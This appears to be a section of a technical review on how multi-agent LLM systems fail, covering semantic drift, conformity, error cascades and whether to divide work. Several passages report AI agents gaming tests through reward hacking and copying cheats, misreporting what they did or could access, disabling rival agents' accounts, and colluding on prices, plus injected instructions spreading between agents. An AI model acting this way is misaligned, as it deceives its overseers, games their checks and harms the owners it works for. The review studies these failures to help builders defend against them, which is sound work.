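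Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using Opus 5, Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and kept its own documents and tools in a container, a software environment that the other agents could not enter. No agent could finish the task alone, but all could find other agents through a directory and message them.

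Several of MAST's failure modes reappeared in this setting. Agents with full access to the directory often contacted nobody unless the task's wording pointed them to material another agent held. In one antitrust case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, but it had never contacted the agent that had it. Other lead agents submitted their work while requests to colleagues were still unanswered, and this was more common in larger teams. Some agents kept requesting material after learning it was unavailable.

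Verification was the clearest weakness. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run reopened a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. An unchecked false claim can spread through a whole group. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, the others accepted this and stopped trying to use the web.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that better models still fail in scenarios designed to expose failures, but such scenarios cannot show how often these failures happen in everyday use or whether they have become rarer since GPT-4o. A company that expects its payment agent to double-check the ledger agent should write that check into the system, because these agents did not do it on their own.

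### When no single message is wrong

Some failures happen even though no single message in the trace is faulty. In the earlier example, a supplier's agreement to a reduced payment became "query resolved, approved" after two summaries, each reasonable on its own. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *semantic drift*, a growing gap between what the first message meant and what the last one means.

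A simple calculation shows why checking each handoff can miss it. Suppose d measures the difference in meaning between two messages, and every agent stays within a small tolerance ε of the message it received:

d(m(i), m(i+1)) ≤ ε for every handoff i.

After K handoffs, all that follows is

d(m(0), m(K)) ≤ Kε.

If the changes all go in one direction, the last message can differ from the first by K times the tolerance, even though every handoff passed its check. Nobody can measure meaning this precisely, but small changes can still add up, so a check on the payment agent's instruction should compare it with the supplier's original email, not just the ledger agent's note.

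In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, agents turned a technical product report into advertising copy over three handoffs, and drift occurred with different initial reports. Advertising encourages exaggeration, so the experiment probably overstates the problem of drift in office work.

Ma and colleagues found drift in a more ordinary workflow, where agents passed on a manager's cautious statement. The manager's reservation was missing from 93.8% of the first summaries they could assess. By the time an agent merged the results, the record contained an approval nobody had given. In the invoice system, "this looks fine, but I want to hear from the warehouse" could turn into "approved by the manager" in the same way.

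*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes another failure, in which an unresolved condition stays in the agents' shared account but no longer works as a prerequisite. For example, the payment agent might still read "warehouse confirmation outstanding" but treat it as background information.

Agents lose information partly because each summary is often based on the previous one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what chains of agents lost when they had to discover rules and leave notes for their successors. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the one before. Notes tend to contain conclusions, and an agent leaves out observations whose importance it cannot yet see. If a supplier overcharges by a few euros each month, no single discrepancy looks worth recording, so an agent that could recognise the pattern may never see the discrepancies.

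Drift does not always build up. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) examined 576 handoffs in which the receiving agent could judge the evidence itself. In 366 of them, the position it received differed from the one it would have reached alone. The receiving agent changed the position in 42% of those cases, and on average moved 24% of the way back towards its own judgement. The sender's written reasons had much more influence than its numerical rating. Giving the payment agent the original invoice should therefore help, but a persuasive note from the ledger agent could still outweigh it.

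Agents working in parallel can also make conflicting decisions. Acharya describes a support agent that marks a complaint as "resolved with refund" while a compliance agent places a hold on the same customer's account. Each acts correctly given the information it has, but the company ends up refunding money on a frozen account. Format checks don't detect the conflict because the agents use different tools and change different records. In long workflows, such conflicts can develop gradually as each agent's context fills with different information.

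Acharya distinguishes three kinds of conflict. Agents may intend contradictory outcomes, such as approving and rejecting the same loan. They may together claim more of a resource than is available, such as 50 and 40 units from a stock of 60. Or one agent may remove something another depends on, as when one cancels an order that the other is about to ship. Ma and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which several service agents each pay a customer compensation within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap.

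Acharya proposes software that detects conflicts by comparing agents' intentions before they act. The idea is more convincing than the experiment behind it. Acharya reports that the software completed all 600 test workflows, compared with 0.2% without safeguards, but the tests simulated the agents' behaviour without running any language models. The results are also hard to reconcile, because the software detected only 65.2% of conflicts, yet a workflow counted as complete only if it ended with no unresolved conflict. The study illustrates how such conflicts arise, but it does not reliably estimate how common they are or how well the software would prevent them.

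### From symptom to missing rule

A structured message removes only some ambiguity. *AgentAsk* (2025) identifies two errors that a check at the handoff could catch: a *data gap*, where a message omits a unit or a condition, and *referential drift*, where agents use the same name for different things. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that "deadline" or "authorised" may mean something different to each organisation. A supplier's agent might mark an invoice "authorised" because the supplier's sales manager signed it, and the company's agent might take this as permission to pay.

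The table below matches symptoms in a trace to the part of the coordination layer that a builder should inspect first. A weak model or a broken tool can cause many of the same symptoms, and finding the responsible agent and step takes further testing.

| Symptom in the trace | Likely failure | Element left unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and ledger agents keep returning the same invoice to each other | Repeated steps | Stopping rule |
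| The final report goes out while a request is still unanswered | Ending too early | Timing |
| An agent retries a rejected login without asking what the app requires | Missing clarification or withheld information | Interface contract; handling of failures |
| A report calls a document unavailable, but another agent holds it | Failure to consult the right agent | List of agents; topology |
| The ledger agent objects to an invoice and the payment agent pays it anyway | Ignored input | Authority |
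| A reviewer approves work after checking only its format | Incomplete verification | Authority to accept results, and the evidence required |
| A correct minority answer disappears after the first exchange | Premature consensus | Aggregation |
| "Approved if the warehouse confirms" becomes "approved" | Semantic drift | Interface contract |
| Two agents use one supplier name for different companies | Referential drift | Interface contract |
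| One agent issues a refund while another freezes the account | Conflicting intentions | Topology; authority |
| The accounts database fails and the invoice still moves on to payment | Skipped check | Handling of failures |

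## How errors and misconduct spread from agent to agent

When agents read each other's work, a fault in one can spread through the whole system. Later agents may build on an early error. An agent with the right answer may give it up because the others disagree. Agents may copy another agent's cheating. Agents with different aims may sabotage each other, or cooperate in ways that harm others.

Two reports classify many of these failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents controlled by one organisation and lists six failure modes: cascading errors, poor communication, copies of one model making the same mistake, conformity, misjudging what other agents know or intend, and mixed motives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also covers agents with different owners,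 and sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Neither report has a separate category for agents copying misconduct, and most of the evidence on it dates from 2026.

### Errors that later agents build on

Reid and colleagues illustrate an error cascade with an invented factory. A forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and predicts demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units at premium prices, a planning agent takes workers off other products, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time the managers notice, the company has committed millions.

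Here the whole error enters at one step, unlike in semantic drift, where meaning changes a little at each handoff. The later steps make the error more expensive and harder to spot. By the time the planning agent acts, the forecast and the materials on their way look like two reasons to believe the figure of 105,000 units, but both come from the same misread chart.

Hammond and colleagues measured how much information is lost along a chain of rewrites. They took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly at the start and fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Facts are likely to be dropped in some of the styles, such as humour, so the experiment is better evidence of lost information than of errors that multiply. The models are also old.

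Newer models are better at noticing false reports, but they need other information to check those reports against. One experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As that rate increased, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its Mythos 5 model stayed near 85%. The agent could catch a lie only because the informants' reports overlapped. Agents in a pipeline often have no overlapping reports to compare, since each agent hears only from the one before it.

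The most useful design choice is therefore to give the checking agent a source that the error cannot have reached. Suppose the reader agent misreads "480,00 euros" as 48,000 euros. A ledger agent that compares this amount with an order from the purchasing department will find the mistake. But if the company lets the reader agent fill in missing orders from the invoices, the order will contain the same error and the ledger agent will find no mismatch. The timing of the check also matters, because a check that runs after the bank transfer can report the loss but not prevent it.

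### Correct minorities that give way

Discussion between agents should also expose errors, but it puts pressure on an agent that alone has the right answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten different groups of three agents on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The agents answered separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and revised their own over two rounds. The researchers compared majority votes taken before and after the discussion.

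Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. It fell for all ten groups on common sense questions, while six of the ten improved in mathematics. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, for a group of one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models answering general knowledge questions. Several of the other changes were too small to mean much, and all three models were small. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents to maximise a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they abandoned them, and in many cases they did so more often.

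*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured the pressure to conform in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question and was then told that several peers had all given the same different answer. When the peers were wrong, models dropped a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact without options. A model that never yielded to its peers would avoid these errors, but it would also reject every valid correction.

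Studies disagree about whether discussion beats a simple vote. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, explain the disagreement with a mathematical model of a choice between a right and a wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees hides its dissent with probability c. An agent that hides its dissent also adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Open dissent makes agents reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. If almost everyone starts out wrong, the small share Z of agents who are right changes from one round to the next as follows:

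Z(t+1) ≈ Z(t) × [1 − ca + (1 − c)γ].

The term ca is the loss of correct agents who hide their view and then abandon it. The term (1 − c)γ is the gain from open dissent. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means

c < γ / (γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, a correct minority dies out if its members hide their disagreement more than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models, partly by asking each agent for an answer that nobody else would see. The further a team's rate of hiding was above its threshold, the less the team gained from discussion. Instructions to answer honestly reduced hiding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. Forcing agents to always hide their dissent nearly eliminated the gain. Forcing them never to hide it helped only one of four models, because the other three already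 gave the same answers in private and in public. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also helped, because they adopted the majority's answer more readily with it on. The private answer is also an output, and the researchers do not claim that it shows what a model believes.

Groups of good models can fail badly when the decisive evidence is split among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, for example between two job candidates. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were held by individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

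A builder can reduce conformity by collecting every agent's answer and evidence before any agent sees another's. The same applies to voting, since Reid and colleagues expect agents to conform if they can see each other's votes. Discussion may not be worth adding when the agents have the same evidence. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which debate and independent answers were about equally accurate when the same rule was used to merge the answers. If only the ledger agent can see that the company cancelled an order, its objection should stop the payment until someone checks the cancellation, without a discussion in which two less informed agents could persuade it to back down.

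### How cheating spreads

Agents also copy misconduct. The most thorough evidence is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design, analysis and predictions for each in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a visible test file in which one expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed a test. Under the instructions, agents could not tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain why if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models then confirmed them without information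 about which condition the agent had been in.

In the team experiments, an agent could also open a shared record of its teammates' earlier code. Most records marked each submission as accepted or rejected based only on whether it passed the visible tests. Vaid often planted a real agent's cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so only the large differences matter.

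| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests counts as accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after review by another agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
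| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Cheating also began without a planted example. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance in the team instructions. Once an accepted cheat appeared, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap could arise because agents cheat more on some problems, but the planted records gave almost the same result.

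The effect varied widely between models. When they could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid's sample is narrower than its total of 20,111 agents from six commercial models suggests, because the total counts an agent again in every round it works and GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for about 80% of it.

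Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. The reviewing agent approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. Later agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why a single sentence about acceptance had such a large effect. The cheat may also give them a method to copy, since it is the only code in the record that passes every test. A rejection removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method. Removing rejected code from the record might therefore work better, though Vaid has not tested this.

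The habit carried over to new work within a conversation. On second problems with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Losing context at the handoff, which is usually harmful, removed most of the effect here.

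Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole rise, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%. Cheating also depended on the task, since agents followed the rule in all 3,055 cases on a second problem.

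Warnings helped most when they came early, and their placement mattered. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A message in the team chat reduced cheating, but an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and letting warnings reach the team before work is accepted.

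These percentages do not measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary use, because every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

The ranking of models may not hold in other settings either. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models until they learned to fool the testing software, then showed their code to other models. After seeing three to ten such submissions from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 52% to 85% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed and received the error messages, it then cheated in 15% to 25% of those cases, so a company cannot rely on one maker's models being immune.

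Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for cheating to grow. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small share x of them are cheats. Then

x(t+1) ≈ R × x(t), where R = kθ / u.

Here θ is the probability that an agent cheats after seeing one cheat among the k examples, and u is the probability that it solves the task when it sees none. Cheating spreads if R is above 1. Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.1. If agents solve 80% of tasks, R is 0.625 and cheating dies out, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. If they solve 40%, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. Cheating did grow in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, and the justifications for the copied code became more persuasive as it passed down the chain.

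Cheating also affected the coordination layer. It spread from planners to programmers through written plans, and several orchestrators gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it. A separate reviewing agent blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the tests had passed, so a reviewer should judge the work before seeing the test results.

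Cheating has also spread between agents when nobody planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. In another incident, agents used a message board to share ways of cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says these agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged the misconduct more than caused it.

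In the invoice system, a rule that accepts any invoice with an order number would be the equivalent of a faulty test. One agent might invent a number to clear a difficult invoice, and other agents that consult the accepted records could learn to do the same. The company can prevent this by looking up each number in the purchasing department's list before accepting the invoice.

Outsiders can exploit the same channels. An email may contain hidden instructions, and an agent that obeys them may repeat them in its messages to others. Hammond and colleagues describe research on networks of up to a million agents in which hostile instructions spread through routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. One defence is to label instructions with their source.

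### Conflict and collusion

Agents can work against each other even when they run on the same model and none starts out hostile. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the other two. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

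Contradictory targets can cause a conflict that develops more slowly. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, one agent must keep products in stock and a second must avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. The second agent delays orders, so the first marks everything as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent does what its target rewards, but the company loses its bulk discounts and any real control over spending.

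Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules require drivers to pull over to opposite sides for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

Collusion is a problem of too much cooperation. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence from simpler software in a real market, a study of German petrol stations which found that adopting pricing algorithms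 raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

### Why one owner and several owners need different remedies

A company that owns all the agents can treat a conflict between them as a mistake in its own instructions. It can choose one programming language, rank its targets, or have agents stop and ask a person when their tasks conflict. It can also read every trace and reverse a result it should not have accepted.

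None of this works when the agents have different owners, because each agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants. For example, a supplier's agent seeks early payment while the company's agent seeks to pay late. Making both agents more faithful to their owners does not remove the conflict. Hammond and colleagues argue that remedies that depend on changing agents' goals are unlikely to help when self-interested companies build the agents independently. The alternatives are to make cooperation more rewarding than conflict, for instance through payments or penalties, or to let each side verify the other's promises. Much of the research on verifiable promises was still theoretical in early 2025.

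How open agents should be also depends on whether they work for the same company. Within one company, an agent that withholds a relevant fact is usually malfunctioning, and its owner can instruct it to share. An agent dealing with another company may need to withhold information. A purchasing agent, for example, should not reveal the highest price it would accept. More communication can solve coordination problems within a company, but it can also make price-fixing easier between competitors. Closing the private channel was not enough to prevent this in the simulated market, so a regulator has to monitor prices or change the market's rules. One study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that requiring sellers to set prices in larger increments can hinder collusion.

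The two owners also need to agree on what counts as accepted. If the supplier's agent reports a full delivery and the company's agent reports a short one, neither owner has reason to trust the other's agent. Their contract can specify what evidence settles a dispute, such as a delivery note signed at the warehouse, and who decides if the note is missing.

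## Deciding whether to divide the work, and where

When one agent does the whole job, it can't lose messages to other agents or be talked out of a right answer by them, so a builder needs a reason to divide the work. Two mathematical results from 2026 favour a single agent, while a theorem and a million-step demonstration from 2025 favour many. Most of the conflict disappears once both sides account for the same two effects: an agent's attention gets worse as its context grows, and incomplete summaries lose information when work passes between agents. A builder who estimates both effects can calculate roughly how many steps to give each agent.

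### The case for one agent

A summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, build their argument on this fact. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has before it, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

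I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

If a second agent answers after reading M, a single agent with C could write the same message and then answer exactly as the second agent would, so it would be right equally often. The best possible single agent therefore makes no more errors than the best possible team. It may make fewer, because it can still consult whatever M leaves out.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a more general version. The theorem covers any finite network of agents in which messages only flow forwards, and each agent may also receive its own information, such as a database query result. Whatever penalty each mistake carries, the network's average loss is at least as large as that of a single decision maker that has all the same information and makes the best possible use of it. Adding planners, critics or reviewers cannot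 reduce the loss below that limit unless they bring in new information.

The theory also gives the cost of a handoff. Suppose an agent must state a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. If it works from a message M instead of the full information H, its average penalty rises by at least

I(Y; H | M),

which is the information about the answer that H contains and M does not. Along a chain of agents these losses add up, and none of them can be negative.

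Ao and colleagues illustrated this with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly by itself. Relays of two, three and five agents answered 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5% correctly, the last no better than guessing. The test was deliberately harsh because only the first agent saw the question. A builder would normally pass the question along, so the figures show how much accuracy a bad handoff can lose, not what a typical system loses. On 50 of the questions, changing the agents' messages from prose to a probability for each option raised a three-agent relay's accuracy from 58.1% to 75.2%.

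New information made a large difference in a further test, which asked the model about 200 fictional entities it could not know. The model answered 24.3% of the questions correctly without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. But a single agent used the tool, so this result supports giving agents better evidence and does not support adding a second agent.

Both proofs assume an ideal reader. Tran and Kiela call this condition "perfect context utilization", meaning that an agent gets as much out of a long context as out of a short one. If a real agent effectively works from a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more information than M provides. The agent may then do better with a clean summary than with a long, cluttered original.

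Their experiments fit this account. They gave single agents and teams the same number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, and asked them factual questions that take several steps to answer. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 37.6% for a chain of agents and 38.0% for debating agents. With 100 tokens, debating agents averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system produced useful reasoning with so few. When they heavily corrupted the context, the single agent lost its lead. Most of these differences are small, and the questions had short contexts, which put a single agent at the least disadvantage.

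### The case for division

Long tasks are hard for a single agent because small failure rates compound. *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task by its depth d, the number of sequential steps, and its width w, the number of different skills each step requires. If an agent succeeds at each skill with probability q, it completes a step with probability s = q^w and the whole task with probability s^d.

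Now let N agents attempt every step, and let an aggregator pick the right answer with probability r whenever at least one agent has found it. The team completes the task with probability

[r(1 − (1 − s)^N)]^d.

(The printed definition has r outside the power, but the theorem's limits require it inside.) Where the team does better, its relative advantage grows without limit as depth increases, but levels off at (rN)^d − 1 as width increases.

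For example, an agent that completes 90% of steps finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time. Three such agents with a perfect aggregator would complete 99.9% of steps and finish the task 98% of the time. But if the aggregator recognises the right answer only 90% of the time, the team completes 89.9% of steps and does slightly worse than the single agent. The theorem also assumes that the agents' final answers are independent, although copies of one model often make the same mistake. It does not account for the team's extra calls.

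The theorem is weaker support for dividing the work than it seems, because every agent in it attempts every step and hands nothing on. It supports repeated attempts, and Tang and colleagues tested it on debating agents that all worked on the same problem.

The million-step demonstration does involve dividing the work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

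Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh agent. Each agent received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned its move and the new position for the next agent. For each move, the system collected at least three answers and accepted the first move to lead every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs of confused reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, completed the whole puzzle this way without an error.

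The voting rule explains how this was possible. If each answer is right with probability p and has one wrong rival, the right move gets k votes ahead first with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong move wins about once in a billion contests, so a million-move run succeeds about 99.9% of the time if errors are independent. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes in that run. Dividing the work into single moves also made voting practical, because votes only count together if they match exactly, and separate answers that each cover many moves rarely match.

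The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The agents received the strategy in advance, someone had already defined the steps, and the position of the disks contains all the information the next agent needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan over many steps. Each agent answers one question and uses no tools, so the system is less like a team than like an ordinary program that calls a model about three million times.

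### Two taxes in one model

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain the disagreement with a model that contains both costs. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger of L transactions, one per step. Let ε be the probability that a step fails. The *per-step loss* is

g = −ln(1 − ε).

For small failure rates, g is almost equal to ε, so a step that fails 1% of the time has a loss of about 0.01. If steps fail independently and the task succeeds only when every step does, the steps' success probabilities multiply, so their losses, which are logarithmic, add. The probability of success is then e^(−G), where G is the sum of the per-step losses, and the arrangement with the smaller G is more reliable.

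In the simplest version of the model, the loss rises linearly with the context length c, so g(c) = g₀ + λc. Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for the ledger as an illustration and did not measure them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| g₀ | Loss per step with an empty context | 0.002 |
| λ | Extra loss per token of context | 0.000005 |
| c₀ | Length of the task statement | 1,000 tokens |
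| k | Tokens that each transaction adds | 400 |
| s | Length of the summary at a handoff | 300 tokens |
| h | Handoff tax | 0.02 |

A single agent carries everything it has read, so its context at step t is c₀ + kt tokens long. Its loss at that step is

g₀ + λ(c₀ + kt).

Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every transaction. Each agent except the first sees the task statement, a summary and one transaction, and the system pays the handoff tax for its arrival. Its loss is

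g₀ + λ(c₀ + s + k) + h.

At step t the single agent therefore loses more than the fresh agent by

λ[k(t − 1) − s] − h.

This is negative early in the task, when a handoff costs more than it saves. With the ledger's values, the single agent does better up to the eleventh transaction and worse from the twelfth onwards. By then the early handoffs have put the divided system behind, so it needs further steps to catch up. The first step is the same for both systems. Adding the differences from step 2 to step L, and using 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1) = L(L − 1)/2, gives division a total advantage of

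D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h).

Division wins when D(L) is positive, which means

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

For the ledger, λs = 0.0015 and λk = 0.002, so the threshold is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, and one-step agents first do better at 22 transactions. The threshold is lower if accuracy falls faster with context or if each step adds more text, and higher if handoffs lose more.

### How many steps each agent should take

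Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, because it pays the handoff tax as often as possible. Suppose each agent takes m transactions instead. On a long ledger, the material that an agent accumulates during its own share adds about λkm/2 to the average loss per step. Each handoff now serves m steps, so it adds h/m. The builder wants the smallest value of

λkm/2 + h/m.

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative λk/2 − h/m² to zero gives

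m = √(2h / (λk)).

For the ledger, the best share is √(0.04 / 0.002) = √20, or about 4.5 transactions per agent. Quadrupling the handoff tax would only double that share.

The sums for a ledger of 20 transactions show how much the choice matters.

- One agent has a loss of 0.009 at the first transaction, and each later one adds 0.002, up to 0.047 at the twentieth. The average is 0.028, so the total is 20 × 0.028 = 0.56. The probability of success is e^(−0.56), or 57%.
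- With one-step agents, the first has a loss of 0.009. Each of the other 19 has a loss of 0.0105 for the step and 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 0.009 + 19 × 0.0305 = 0.5885, which gives 56%.
- With five-step agents, the first has a loss of 0.009 + 0.011 + 0.013 + 0.015 + 0.017 = 0.065. Each of the other three also carries the summary through five steps, which adds 5 × 0.0015 = 0.0075, and pays 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425, which gives 71%.

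The same method gives the success rate for other shares.

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Loss from steps | Loss from handoffs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.2085 | 0.38 | 56% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.227 | 0.18 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.264 | 0.08 | 71% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.2825 | 0.06 | 71% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 67% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 57% |

The builder does not need a precise estimate, since any share between two and ten does much better than either extreme.

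The crossover at 22 transactions assumes a handoff after every transaction, so Anchan and Sen's advice to use one agent for ledgers of up to 21 holds only against that alternative. If each agent handles a larger share, dividing the work is worthwhile from eight transactions up. When a fresh agent takes over halfway through eight transactions, its context is 4 × 400 − 300 = 1,300 tokens shorter on each of the remaining four steps. That saves 0.000005 × 1,300 × 4 = 0.026, which is more than the 0.02 lost to the handoff.

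Dividing the work can also help a great deal and still leave the system unreliable. On a ledger of 100 transactions, a single agent would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts, while a chain of agents that each handle five steps would succeed 16% of the time.

### Why the earlier results disagree

If accuracy does not depend on context length, λ is zero and a handoff saves nothing, so one agent is at least as good as any division, however long the task. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion assuming perfect use of the context, as do Ao and colleagues assuming a central decision maker with unlimited capacity. The match with Ao and colleagues is loose, because their communication loss describes a perfect decision maker, while the handoff tax describes whatever agent is actually running. Anchan and Sen call the relation an analogy.

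The million-step puzzle is the opposite case. Even if every step went perfectly, a chain of L agents could succeed with probability at most e^(−(L − 1)h), where h is the handoff tax. With the ledger's tax of 0.02, the chance of success after a million handoffs would be at most e^(−20,000). A chain that long needs a tax of about one millionth or less. Passing on the exact position of the disks achieves this because the next agent needs nothing else. A written summary of an email exchange is unlikely to have a tax nearly that low.

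Tang and colleagues assume that a single agent does not get worse as its context grows and that a team makes no handoffs. Their result depends on whether the agents' errors are independent and whether extra attempts are free, so it can't be used to decide where to divide a task.

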